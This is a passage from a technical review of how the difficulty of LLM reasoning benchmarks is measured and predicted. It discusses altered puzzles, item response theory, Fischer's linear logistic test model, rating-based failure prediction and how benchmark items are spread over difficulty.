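In *HardcoreLogic*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of change on the same games. They made 5,250 altered puzzles from ten games, including ZebraLogic. Some puzzles had more candidate solutions. Some had more demanding constraints, such as a clue that no longer gave an exact distance between houses. Others had an unusual form, such as sudoku with letters instead of digits, or changed rules, such as sudoku whose diagonals must also contain no repeats. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each change lowered the accuracy of open-weight models. The table gives the estimates for six games in percentage points, with a dash where they did not test a change.

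| Game | More candidates | Harder constraints | Unusual form | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binario (a grid of two symbols) | −74 | −2 | – | – |
| Sudoku | −39 | – | −23 | −14 |
| Minesweeper | −25 | – | 0 | −30 |
| ZebraLogic | – | −34 | – | – |
| Tower of Hanoi | – | – | −23 | – |
| Navigation (finding a route) | – | −10 | – | −6 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that complexity is the main source of difficulty. This is true of the number of candidates. Increasing it lowered scores by 39 points on average in the games where they varied it. Harder constraints lowered scores by only 12 points on average, about the same as an unusual form (12) or changed rules (13). The study may overestimate the effect of more candidates, because it counted an answer as wrong if the model was still reasoning after 32,768 tokens, and bigger puzzles take longer to work through.

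Some of the changes to form and rules also change the formal difficulty. Sudoku with extra diagonal rules took the Z3 solver more decisions and conflicts than ordinary sudoku, so some of the drop could have been predicted from a formal measure. Irregular regions in sudoku, which the researchers class as a change of form, also alter the constraints. Only a change such as replacing digits with letters leaves the problem the same. Liang and colleagues measured how strange the new forms were using perplexity, which isn't a formal measure because it depends on the probability a language model assigns to the text.

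Minesweeper is the reverse case. Each number normally gives how many mines are next to its square, but in the altered game it gives the number of clusters of adjacent mines. The researchers added more clues to keep the solution unique. Z3 then needed fewer decisions than on the original puzzles, but models' accuracy fell by 30 points.

Unfamiliar rules may be only part of the explanation. Under the new rule, a 1 could mean a single mine or several that touch, so checking each clue takes more work. The number of solver decisions doesn't include that work, but another formal measure might. The case is therefore clearer evidence against solver decisions as a measure than against formal complexity in general. Still, the researchers found that misunderstanding the puzzle and applying the wrong method became more common across the altered puzzles, as one would expect if models were following habits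 from the standard games.

### Depth crossed with plausibility

An experiment that varies structure and wording together can show whether their effects add up or interact. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) varies both in centre-embedded sentences, in which one clause sits inside another. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has a depth of 1, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has a depth of 2. The study uses 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each depth from 1 to 6. The implausible sentences pair each noun with a verb that suits a different noun, so that a mailman seats a waiter and the waiter delivers mail.

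Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 80 percent of questions correctly at depth 1 and between 24 and 52 percent at depth 6. Plausibility made little difference at depths 1 and 2, but from depth 3 the models did better on plausible sentences, and by depth 6 the average gap was over 9 percentage points. Depth was therefore a useful predictor of accuracy, but a less complete one for deeper sentences.

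Accuracy varied widely between questions. When asked what someone did, models were right 79 percent of the time on plausible sentences and 51 percent on implausible ones. When asked about the consequences of someone's involvement, they did slightly better on implausible sentences (20 percent) than on plausible ones (15 percent). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led models to the wrong consequence.

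Extended reasoning raised Claude's accuracy at depth 6 on every kind of question:

| Claude 3.7 Sonnet at depth 6, accuracy (%) | Plausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (who did what) | 80.9 | 94.6 | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| Medium (counting and nested references) | 55.7 | 84.1 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Hard (causes and consequences) | 18.0 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 60.8 |

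With reasoning, Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences shrank from 38 points to 3 on easy questions. Claude could evidently work out these sentences, and had been relying on what usually happens in the world. But on medium questions, the gap grew from almost nothing to 13 points. For DeepSeek and Gemini, reasoning helped more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. Reasoning therefore greatly reduces the number of failures but does not reliably remove the effect of wording.

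The pairs are less closely matched than the edited puzzles because the plausible and implausible sentences use different nouns and verbs. The odd verbs, such as "echolocated", may themselves cause mistakes. The researchers also corrected scoring errors by hand only in the plausible half, though these affected just 1 percent of answers.

### Newer models

Changing only the wording of a problem now reduces the strongest models' accuracy less than it used to. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 14 kinds of rewording to problems from the 2024 AIME. Frontier models lost little accuracy, while open-weight models lost up to 55 percent of their accuracy on average.

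Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, similarly found that most models still solved logic puzzles about what people know when the puzzles were retold with new stories. In the classic version, children can see mud on one another's foreheads but not on their own. Their father announces that at least one is muddy, then repeatedly asks who knows whether they are. A lone muddy child sees no mud and knows at once. If two are muddy, each sees one muddy child who doesn't know in the first round, so both know in the second. One of the new stories is about gymnasts who know everyone's results except their own.

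Accuracy fell sharply when each person could see only a random selection of the others. Counting rounds no longer solves these puzzles, so the solver has to track which possibilities remain. Gabay and colleagues attribute the drop partly to unfamiliarity, but these puzzles are also harder, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The story also affected accuracy on these puzzles for some models. GPT-5-nano did better with the classic stories and GPT-5 with the new ones.

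In early 2026, models still often failed on famous riddles edited to remove the trick, at least when they did not use extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and 30 edited versions. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. The models solved 85 percent of the riddles and 51 percent of the edited versions, while a group of 100 people solved 50 and 80 percent, respectively.

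Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorised each riddle by giving it the first 40 percent of the text and asking it to continue. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. These opposite effects are the clearest evidence that familiarity itself causes failures. However, the prompt asked for an answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to detect the change.

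*The Model Says Walk* (2026) uses a similar question that isn't adapted from a famous problem. It asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Six of seven open-weight models preferred walking, although the car has to be there. Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving, so the usual link between short distances and walking was at least part of the cause of the error.

The most recent models do much better on trick questions than earlier ones. On SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning that includes many such questions, o1-preview scored 41.7 percent and Gemini 3 Pro later scored 76.4 percent. In September 2026, according to the website Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5 percent, slightly above the average of 83.7 percent for nine people. The questions don't come in matched pairs, so we can't tell from these scores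 whether familiar wording still misleads the models. The gains suggest, however, that failure rates from early 2026 would poorly predict those of later models.

### What item response theory can register

If researchers treat each version of a puzzle as a separate item, IRT can give the trivial chameleon puzzle a higher difficulty than the original. Translating a problem can also shift its difficulty considerably. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted IRT models to 102 language models' answers to 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The arithmetic is the same in every language, but the rank correlation of problem difficulties between pairs of languages averaged only 0.50. It was 0.67 for English and Spanish and 0.19 for French and Telugu.

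Some languages are harder for models overall, so Dhar and colleagues adjusted for that before comparing each item with its English version. About 48 percent of items still shifted in difficulty, by 1.14 on average. An increase in difficulty of that size lowers a 50 percent chance of success to 24 percent. Translation errors could account for some of the shifts. The models also all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent across languages.

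IRT can measure these effects only after models have answered the new version. Assuming that an item's difficulty doesn't depend on its wording would avoid this limitation. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) gives each question a single difficulty in all languages and lets a model's ability vary with the language. The same method could give a model one ability for familiar puzzles and another for disguised ones, so a newly disguised puzzle would have the same difficulty as the original. But this works only if a change of wording affects all items about equally, and Dhar and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't.

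A single ability score for each model can't represent the effect of familiarity either, because it puts the models in the same order on every item. In Malek and colleagues' results, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than Gemma 3 27B on the original puzzles (79 versus 68 percent) but lower on the trivial ones (18 versus 34 percent).

A high difficulty estimate also does not show why an item is hard. The trivial chameleon puzzle could get the same b as a puzzle that needs a long proof, although changing the characters to football fans would make only the chameleon puzzle easier. Malek and colleagues could distinguish the two causes only because they had written a third version. Predicting such failures before any model has tried an item would require measuring how atypical the item is, as well as how complex.

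## Predicting failure on items no model has tried

Item response theory estimates difficulty from models' answers, so a new puzzle has no difficulty estimate until some models have tried it. One way to predict its difficulty is to estimate from old puzzles how much each feature, such as an extra level of proof depth, adds to difficulty, and then add up those amounts for the new puzzle. If the features are measures of formal complexity, the total is a forecast from formal complexity on the same scale as the difficulties estimated from answers.

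### Difficulty as a weighted sum

The psychometrician Gerhard Fischer proposed this method in 1973 as the linear logistic test model. It keeps the Rasch formula, in which success depends on the gap between ability θ and difficulty b. But instead of giving each item its own b, it calculates b as a weighted sum of the item's features. For a set of logic puzzles, the sum might be

b = −2 + 0.5 × depth + 0.8 × split

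where depth is the proof depth, and split is 1 if the solver has to consider separate cases and 0 otherwise. A puzzle with a depth of 4 that needs a case split has b = −2 + 2 + 0.8 = 0.8. A model with θ = 1 then has a 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) = 0.55 chance of solving it, even though no model has tried it.

The fitting procedure picks the three numbers that make the models' answers to the old puzzles most probable. With a thousand old puzzles, the Rasch model would have to estimate a thousand difficulties, while this model estimates only three numbers. The weights are also easy to interpret. In this example, a case split adds the same difficulty as 1.6 extra levels of depth (0.8 divided by 0.5).

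Using the same weights for every model is a strong assumption. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* points out that the weights come from a whole population of test-takers and can change when the population does. For example, if newer models handle deep proofs much better, the old weight for depth will overestimate how hard puzzles that require them are for those models.

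Fischer's model also assumes that two puzzles with the same features are equally difficult. Researchers can check this by giving the new puzzles to many models, estimating b for each puzzle, and comparing each estimate with the forecast. Here is an invented example with the weights above.

| Depth | Case split | Predicted b | Measured b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| 4 | No | 0.0 | 0.6 |
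| 4 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The squared errors add up to 0.70. The squared distances of the measured difficulties from their average, 0.5, add up to 6.14. The two features therefore explain 1 − 0.70/6.14, or 89 percent, of the variance in b.

On a large set of puzzles not used to fit the weights, this percentage would most directly measure how much of empirical difficulty comes from a problem's structure. If it were close to 100, a program could estimate the difficulty of new puzzles about as well as a response matrix could. If it were low, either difficulty would depend mostly on something else, such as wording, or the researchers would have counted the wrong features. They could then examine the puzzles with the largest prediction errors, such as the one in the second row, which is harder than its structure implies. They would also have to allow for noise in b, which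 lowers the percentage even if the features are perfect.

The percentage of variance in item difficulty, b, that the features explain determines how well they can predict a single model's failures. Suppose that difficulties follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, centred on the model's ability. Features that explained all of the variance would give an AUROC of about 0.86, which is below 1 because even an exact difficulty gives only a probability of success. Explaining half of the variance would give about 0.75, and explaining a quarter would give about 0.67.

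Psychometricians have extended Fischer's model, for example to include features of the test-taker, but according to *General Scales*, AI researchers have hardly used these extensions. The largest study of predicting failure on new items uses ratings instead of formal counts.

### Ratings instead of counts

Unlike a proof, whose depth can be counted, a question about medicine or contract law has no obvious structure to measure. To cover all kinds of questions, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses 18 written rubrics. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, finding the relevant information and judging what one does and doesn't know. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, volume and atypicality, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more capability or knowledge. For example, ten easy additions that must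 all be correct have more volume than one, and an unusual question is more atypical than one that appears all over the web. The paper also rates each item's unguessability, which is how hard the answer is to guess, from 0 to 100.

Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5+. For example, a question might describe how each of five groups overlaps with the next and ask how the first relates to the last. This question may be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. A story in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it, may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

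GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample to check its ratings. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the consensus the people reached after discussion. Large disagreements were rare. In one, the people thought that a multiple-choice question on the results of fertilisation needed no knowledge of applied science (level 0), while GPT-4o put it at level 4 and then answered it correctly.

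These demand levels are closest to human-rated difficulty. They are meant to reflect how many people one would need to ask before at least one was very likely to be right, with the number growing tenfold per level. They differ from formal complexity because they depend on a rater's reading of the question, and from empirical difficulty because no model has to attempt the item.

None of the rubrics specifically covers trial and backtracking. Two 3-SAT formulas with equal numbers of variables and clauses would probably get the same ratings, even if a solver had to backtrack far more on one than on the other. Good predictions from these ratings would therefore show that reading an item carefully helps predict failure, without showing that formal complexity does.

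### How well the ratings predict

The researchers ran 15 models on all the items and trained a separate predictor for each model, using only that model's results. This setup covers new items given to a known model. The main predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It used an item's 19 ratings to estimate the probability that the language model would solve it.

They tested it on familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks. In the first test, the held-out items came from tasks that also appeared in the training data. In the second, they held out whole tasks, and in the third, whole benchmarks. The table compares the predictor's AUROC with that of several alternatives. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

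| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings, random forest | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All 19 ratings, weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Text embeddings, random forest | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
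| The other 16 ratings | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The predictor for each language model had to separate that model's successes from its failures, so differences in ability between models could not raise these figures. The weighted sum is a logistic regression, which has the same formula as Fischer's model when applied to a single language model.

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama model did as well as the ratings, but it took 300 GPU hours to train for each model whose failures it predicted. Training the random forest on existing ratings took four seconds. On new benchmarks, the Llama model fell behind, probably because it had learned how particular benchmarks phrase their questions. Its confidence also became less reliable, with average calibration error rising from 0.04 to 0.12, while that of the ratings rose from 0.01 to 0.04.

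Text embeddings, here numerical summaries of the words in a question, did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. The testing method could explain this. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of one benchmark and 30 percent of another. A predictor that learned only the average of its training data, trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, would assign 0.3 to the items of the easy benchmark and 0.9 to those of the hard one. If the researchers pooled the held-out benchmarks before calculating AUROC, this predictor would score below 0.5. The same effect would make every predictor in the last column look somewhat worse than it is.

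The single difficulty rating came from asking GPT-4o how difficult it thought each question was, from 1 to 5. This did surprisingly well, losing only 0.03 between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, so the advantage of the 19 ratings shrank from 0.11 to 0.05. (The captions of the supplementary tables for new tasks and new benchmarks appear to be swapped, so the figures here follow the main text.) A more detailed rubric for general difficulty did worse than the bare question, scoring 0.70, 0.67 and 0.66.

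Ratings of atypicality, volume and unguessability predicted failure about as well as the single rating, except on new benchmarks. The researchers conclude that benchmarks contain a lot of difficulty unrelated to the capabilities they are supposed to test. This is plausible for unguessability, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck. But ratings of volume and atypicality are strongly correlated with most of the other ratings, so they may partly reflect how much reasoning or knowledge an item requires. Leaving out all three ratings lowered AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. The results therefore don't show how many failures are caused by atypicality, volume and unguessability.

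Six ratings were almost enough to predict failure: judging what one knows, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and finding relevant information. Together they reached 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. The most useful ratings differed between model families. Logical reasoning and volume were among the ten most important ratings for the OpenAI and Llama models, but not for the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Because these ratings overlap so much, one may have low importance only because another carries the same information.

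The researchers also tried a formula that needs no trained predictor. They defined each model's ability on each of the 18 scales as the level at which it solves half of the items. For a new item, they applied the Rasch formula to the gap between ability and demand on each scale. For a model with an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, this gives 0.92 for a demand of 2 and 0.38 for a demand of 5. They then combined the 18 results and the unguessability rating in an average that gives extra weight to low values, because a large shortfall on one scale can be enough to cause failure. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.76 on the items used to estimate the abilities.

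Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study on the company's website, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is probably the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88 percent of the forecasts are correct. GPT-4o's AUROC was also lower on new tasks (0.85) and new benchmarks (0.83).

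The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, but none of its models is newer than early 2025. They range from Babbage-002, which solved 10 percent of the items, to o1, which solved 84 percent. Current models would fail far fewer of these items, and the ratings that predicted o1's failures may not predict theirs.

### What "reasoning" benchmarks demand

The ratings can also describe whole benchmarks. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, solved 90.5 percent of GSM8K and 13.3 percent of the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so one could cite this model as evidence either that language models can reason or that they can't. The table gives approximate ratings for these and other benchmarks cited for such claims.

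| Benchmark | Reasoning levels | Other notable demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | About 1 | Few |
| GSM8K | Low | Few |
| MATH500 | Mostly 2 to 3 | Knowledge of mathematics |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | About 3 | Specialist knowledge |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | About 3 | Specialist knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Mostly 3 to 4 | Volume, atypicality |
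| OlymMATH, easy half | Mostly 3, some 4 | Knowledge of mathematics, volume, atypicality |
| OlymMATH, hard half | Mostly 4 | The same, slightly higher |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4 to 5 | Knowledge of mathematics, volume, atypicality |

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* argues that benchmark makers often raise difficulty by adding volume or specialist knowledge rather than harder reasoning. GPQA Diamond is a harder subset of GPQA, but it mainly requires more knowledge, and its reasoning levels are slightly lower. BIG-Bench Extra Hard uses longer inputs and more unusual tasks. A model could improve on either benchmark without becoming better at reasoning. Exceptions include OlymMATH, where reasoning levels rise from the easy half to the hard half, and USAMO 2025, where the proofs are near the top of the reasoning scale.

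The researchers applied a stricter test to the 20 benchmarks in their main experiment. To measure a capability well, a benchmark should have an average level of at least 2 for that capability, with a standard deviation of at least 1, and an average below 2 for every other capability. None of the benchmarks met this standard. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical knowledge and arithmetic, but only its attention ratings were both high and varied enough, because the model has to find the relevant details in a patient's notes.

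The researchers also rated the four puzzles from *The Illusion of Thinking*. The reasoning levels stayed at roughly 2 to 4, while volume varied widely, so the researchers attribute the collapse to volume. This explanation fits Tower of Hanoi, where a larger puzzle needs more of the same moves, but it doesn't explain why Claude failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 crossings and solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves.

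River Crossing also got high ratings for understanding other minds, because the solver has to work out which characters can be left together. But the rule about actors and agents is an ordinary logical constraint, and a puzzle with the same structure about coloured boxes might well get a lower rating. Ratings that are sensitive to the story could help predict failure, since a problem's wording affects models. However, this sensitivity makes it harder to separate the difficulty of the reasoning from everything else, and the claim that harder benchmarks often add no harder reasoning depends on these ratings.

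### Coding tasks

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) uses a method much closer to Fischer's to predict which programming tasks AI agents will fail. An agent here is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. In SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, agents fix problems in real software projects. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they work at the command line. In GSO, they must make a program run nearly as fast as an expert's version.

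Ge and colleagues first fit a Rasch model to existing results, which gives each task a difficulty. They then fit a weighted sum of the task's features to predict this difficulty. Unlike Fischer's model, this method allows tasks with the same features to differ in difficulty. The features include embeddings of the task's text and 15 ratings by a language model, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs or how easy it is to verify a solution. To rate a task, the language model receives the task description, the state of the software project, the tests that a solution must pass and a correct solution.

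To predict an agent's success on a new task, they put the agent's known ability and the task's predicted difficulty into the Rasch formula. For tasks from a benchmark that no agent has tried, they train on the other three benchmarks and calculate the agent's ability as the sum of separate abilities for its language model and scaffold. The table gives the AUROC in both settings. The top row for each setting uses only past success rates, and the bottom row uses difficulties fitted to the agents' actual answers.

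| Setting and method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks: success rate only | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| New tasks: embeddings | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| New tasks: ratings | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| New tasks: both | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| New tasks: measured difficulty | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| New benchmark: success rate only | – | 0.57 | 0.64 | – |
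| New benchmark: embeddings | – | 0.67 | 0.72 | – |
| New benchmark: ratings | – | 0.70 | 0.74 | – |
| New benchmark: both | – | 0.67 | 0.72 | – |
| New benchmark: measured difficulty | – | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |

These figures are not comparable with those for the 19 ratings in the *Nature* study. A forecast from success rates alone treats all new tasks as equally hard, yet its AUROC here is well above 0.5. The AUROC must therefore include comparisons between agents, and part of it comes from separating strong agents from weak ones. The figures for measured difficulty are also slightly too high, because the fit included the answers being predicted.

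On new tasks, embeddings and ratings together close about half of the gap between the top and bottom rows for SWE-bench Verified and about a third for Terminal-Bench. Even when the rater had the correct solution, much of what makes a task hard for agents remained unpredicted until agents had tried it.

Much of the predictive information was not in the task description. For SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the description alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.85 when the rater also saw the project, the tests and the solution. For GSO, the figures were 0.71 and 0.77, and most of that gain disappeared without the solution. For Terminal-Bench, the extra material hardly helped. Computing proof length and proof depth similarly requires a proof as well as the puzzle. Ge and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the extra material causes the difficulty or only reveals what an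 expert could have inferred from the description.

Another of their experiments shows how valuable measured difficulty is. They predicted the results of new combinations of language models and scaffolds on tasks that other agents had already tried. Predictions based only on the share of other agents that solved each task had an AUROC of 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.84 on Terminal-Bench. That is slightly better than the forecasts for new tasks, which used the agent's known ability and everything the rater could read about the task. Adding the abilities of the language model and the scaffold raised the AUROC to 0.93 and 0.92. However, this method needs earlier results for both the language model and the scaffold, so it can't forecast how a newly released language model will do.

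### Why prediction gets worse on new benchmarks

For the coding tasks, AUROC drops more on a new benchmark than the loss of information about tasks seems to explain. On SWE-bench Pro and GSO, ratings alone close about a third of the gap for new tasks and slightly more than a third when the whole benchmark is new. The comparison is rough because the two settings start from different success rates, but it suggests that the ratings transferred reasonably well and that past success rates became less useful because they came from other benchmarks. Adding embeddings improved forecasts for new tasks from a known benchmark but worsened them for a new benchmark, consistent with the embeddings' poor results in the *Nature* study.

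An earlier version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that the decline in AUROC from new tasks to new benchmarks was generally larger for the six reasoning models (0.05 to 0.12) than for the other nine (at most 0.06).

| Model | Items solved (%) | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
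| o1 | 84 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 77 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 14B, trained on R1's output | 70 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's output | 56 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The researchers offer two explanations. One is that 20 benchmarks don't cover enough combinations of demands. A chemistry benchmark may need a mix of knowledge and reasoning that appears nowhere else in the data, so a predictor trained on the other 19 has to extrapolate. The other is that too few of the items are very hard. If the strongest models have a good chance of success even at level 5, the ratings can't be used to identify items that those models will almost certainly fail.

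A lack of hard items can't be the main reason for the difference between reasoning models and the rest. GPT-4o and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved almost the same share of the items, yet GPT-4o's AUROC fell by 0.03 and the Qwen model's by 0.12. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed nearly half of the items, and its AUROC fell by 0.11.

Gaps in the combinations of demands fit the results better, but because all 15 models answered the same items, the gaps would have to matter more for reasoning models. This could happen if training a model to reason at length makes its abilities more uneven. In the study, the small Qwen models gained a lot in logical and quantitative reasoning but still had the limited knowledge of small models. A predictor trained mostly on benchmarks where the main difficulty is reasoning would then misjudge them on a benchmark where the main difficulty is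 knowledge.

The weighted sum of the 19 ratings shows the same pattern. For GPT-4o, its AUROC was 0.83 on new tasks and 0.81 on new benchmarks, but for both o1 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it fell from 0.76 to 0.61. Weights learned on some benchmarks evidently carried over to others much better for GPT-4o than for the reasoning models. For the Qwen model, GPT-4o's single difficulty rating did slightly better on new benchmarks (0.70) than the random forest with all 19 ratings (0.69). Fitting the weights separately within each benchmark would show whether they differ more between benchmarks for reasoning models.

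## What the findings mean for building benchmarks

Builders of reasoning benchmarks can start from either measure of difficulty. With formal complexity, they write a program that generates items over a grid of settings, such as puzzles with three to six houses and few or many solver conflicts. With empirical difficulty, they collect a large pool of questions, run current models on them and keep those that best separate strong models from weak ones.

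A generator can supply fresh items and answer keys for every test, and the builder can raise the settings if models begin to solve the hardest items. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) describes a method in which a language model chooses the settings to reach a target difficulty. The measured difficulty of the resulting benchmarks differed from the target by 5.3 to 13.2 percent, while simpler methods produced errors two to four times as large.

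But a method like this can reach its target just by making items longer. Volume is usually the easiest setting to raise, and the demand ratings in *General Scales* suggest that benchmark makers often raise it. A test whose hardest level is a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi mostly measures whether a model can write out 4,095 moves without a mistake.

A builder who uses models' answers to select items knows how precisely those items measure a given ability, and adaptive testing can then reach good precision with few items. But the resulting test is fitted to those models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports experiments that filtered questions against one model and tested 18 models. Filtering lowered scores most for models related to the one used as the filter, and the ranking of models depended on which model was used. Filtering also favoured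 questions whose answers human annotators disagreed on.

Faulty questions are a bigger problem when models are strong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in three benchmarks. Only four of the 152 cases reviewed were the model's mistakes. The others came from flawed questions, wrong reference answers or graders that rejected correct answers. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. A benchmark made up only of questions this model always failed would have looked extremely hard but measured almost nothing about physics.

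A generator that computes its own answer key avoids the common fault of wrong answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examines Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Among the problematic questions, reviewers found that the answer was invalid or doubtful more often than the problem statement was.

### How items are spread over difficulty

Either method can leave a benchmark with many items at some levels of difficulty and none at others. Sun, Yu and colleagues looked for such patterns in 25 benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026). They estimated item difficulties with the Rasch model and rescaled them so that each benchmark's easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1. The estimates used the answers of 12 open-weight models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters for 21 of the benchmarks, and published results for the other four, which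 test agents.

They then calculated the mismatch, which is the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to match a target distribution, and the largest gap, which is the longest stretch of the scale without any items.

Suppose a benchmark has items at 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and the target is an even spread, with items at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The items would have to move by 0.025, 0.175, 0.075 and 0.025. The mismatch is the average of these distances, 0.075. The largest gap is 0.5, between 0.2 and 0.7.

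Suppose that training raises a model's success rate from 40 to 80 percent on items with difficulties between 0.25 and 0.65, and changes nothing else. The benchmark has no items in that range, so its score stays the same no matter how many times one runs the test. Adding an item at 0.45 would reduce the largest gap between difficulties to 0.25, and the same training would then raise the score by 8 points.

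Sun and colleagues prove three theorems about these figures. The first bounds how much a mismatch can distort a comparison between two models. If one model's lead over the other changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, its lead on the benchmark differs from its lead under the target distribution by at most L times the mismatch. With L = 0.5 and a mismatch of 0.164, the distortion is at most about 8 percentage points, so a 10-point lead under the target distribution can't become a deficit on the benchmark.

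The second theorem justifies an even spread as the default target. If nobody knows where on the scale two models differ, only an even spread guarantees that the measured lead is at least as large as the average lead over the whole scale.

The third theorem generalises the example of the unseen improvement. If a model improves only over a range no wider than the largest gap between items, that range may contain no items, and then no statistical test can detect the improvement better than chance. A wider range must contain at least one item, so enough repeated runs will reveal the improvement.

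| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch with an even spread | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC23 (mathematics competition) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.1, and eight had a gap of at least 0.1. Six of those eight have 50 items or fewer. Thirty items placed at random would leave a largest gap of about 0.13 on average, so the gaps in the three AIME editions (0.12 to 0.18) mostly reflect how short the competition is. As Sun and colleagues point out, a gap in a short test can still hide an improvement. HumanEval's gap has another cause, since 164 items placed at random would leave a largest gap of only about 0.035 on average.

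Neither figure can show that a whole benchmark has become too easy, because the scale runs from the benchmark's own easiest item to its hardest. ZebraLogic's figures would still be good even if every new model solved all 1,000 puzzles.

The third theorem also allows improvements that the Rasch model rules out. Under the Rasch formula, a small rise in a language model's ability raises its chance of success on every item. The gain on an item two units above or below the language model's ability is still about 40 percent of the gain on an item that matches it, so a benchmark with no items in the middle of the scale would miss little of the improvement. But training can have more local effects. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, models improved most on items about as difficult as those they had trained on.

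### Filling the gaps

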